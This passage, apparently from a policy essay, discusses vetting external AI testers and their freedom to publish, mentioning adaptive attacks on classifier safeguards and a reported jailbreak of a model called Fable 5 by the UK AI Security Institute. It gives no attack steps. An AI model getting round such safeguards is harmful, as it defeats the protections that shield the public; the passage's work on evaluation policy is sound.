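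Vetting testers makes more sense for research on biological weapons, because they have to obtain dangerous answers and judge whether they are correct. It also helps with adaptive attacks on layered safeguards, because a trusted tester may need to see why a classifier blocked each attempt. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 reported that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken single exchanges within hours and longer autonomous tasks within days. Vetted testers can do this work well, but the public benefits much less if they cannot publish how severe a problem was and how long the company took to respond.

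Studies of a company's monitoring and its response to alarms need embedded access, while research on a model's internal mechanisms can often use open weights. Freedom to publish matters most for embedded assessors, because no other outsider can check their conclusions. They cannot reveal every trade secret, but they should at least be free to say, as METR did, how much of their evidence the company removed.
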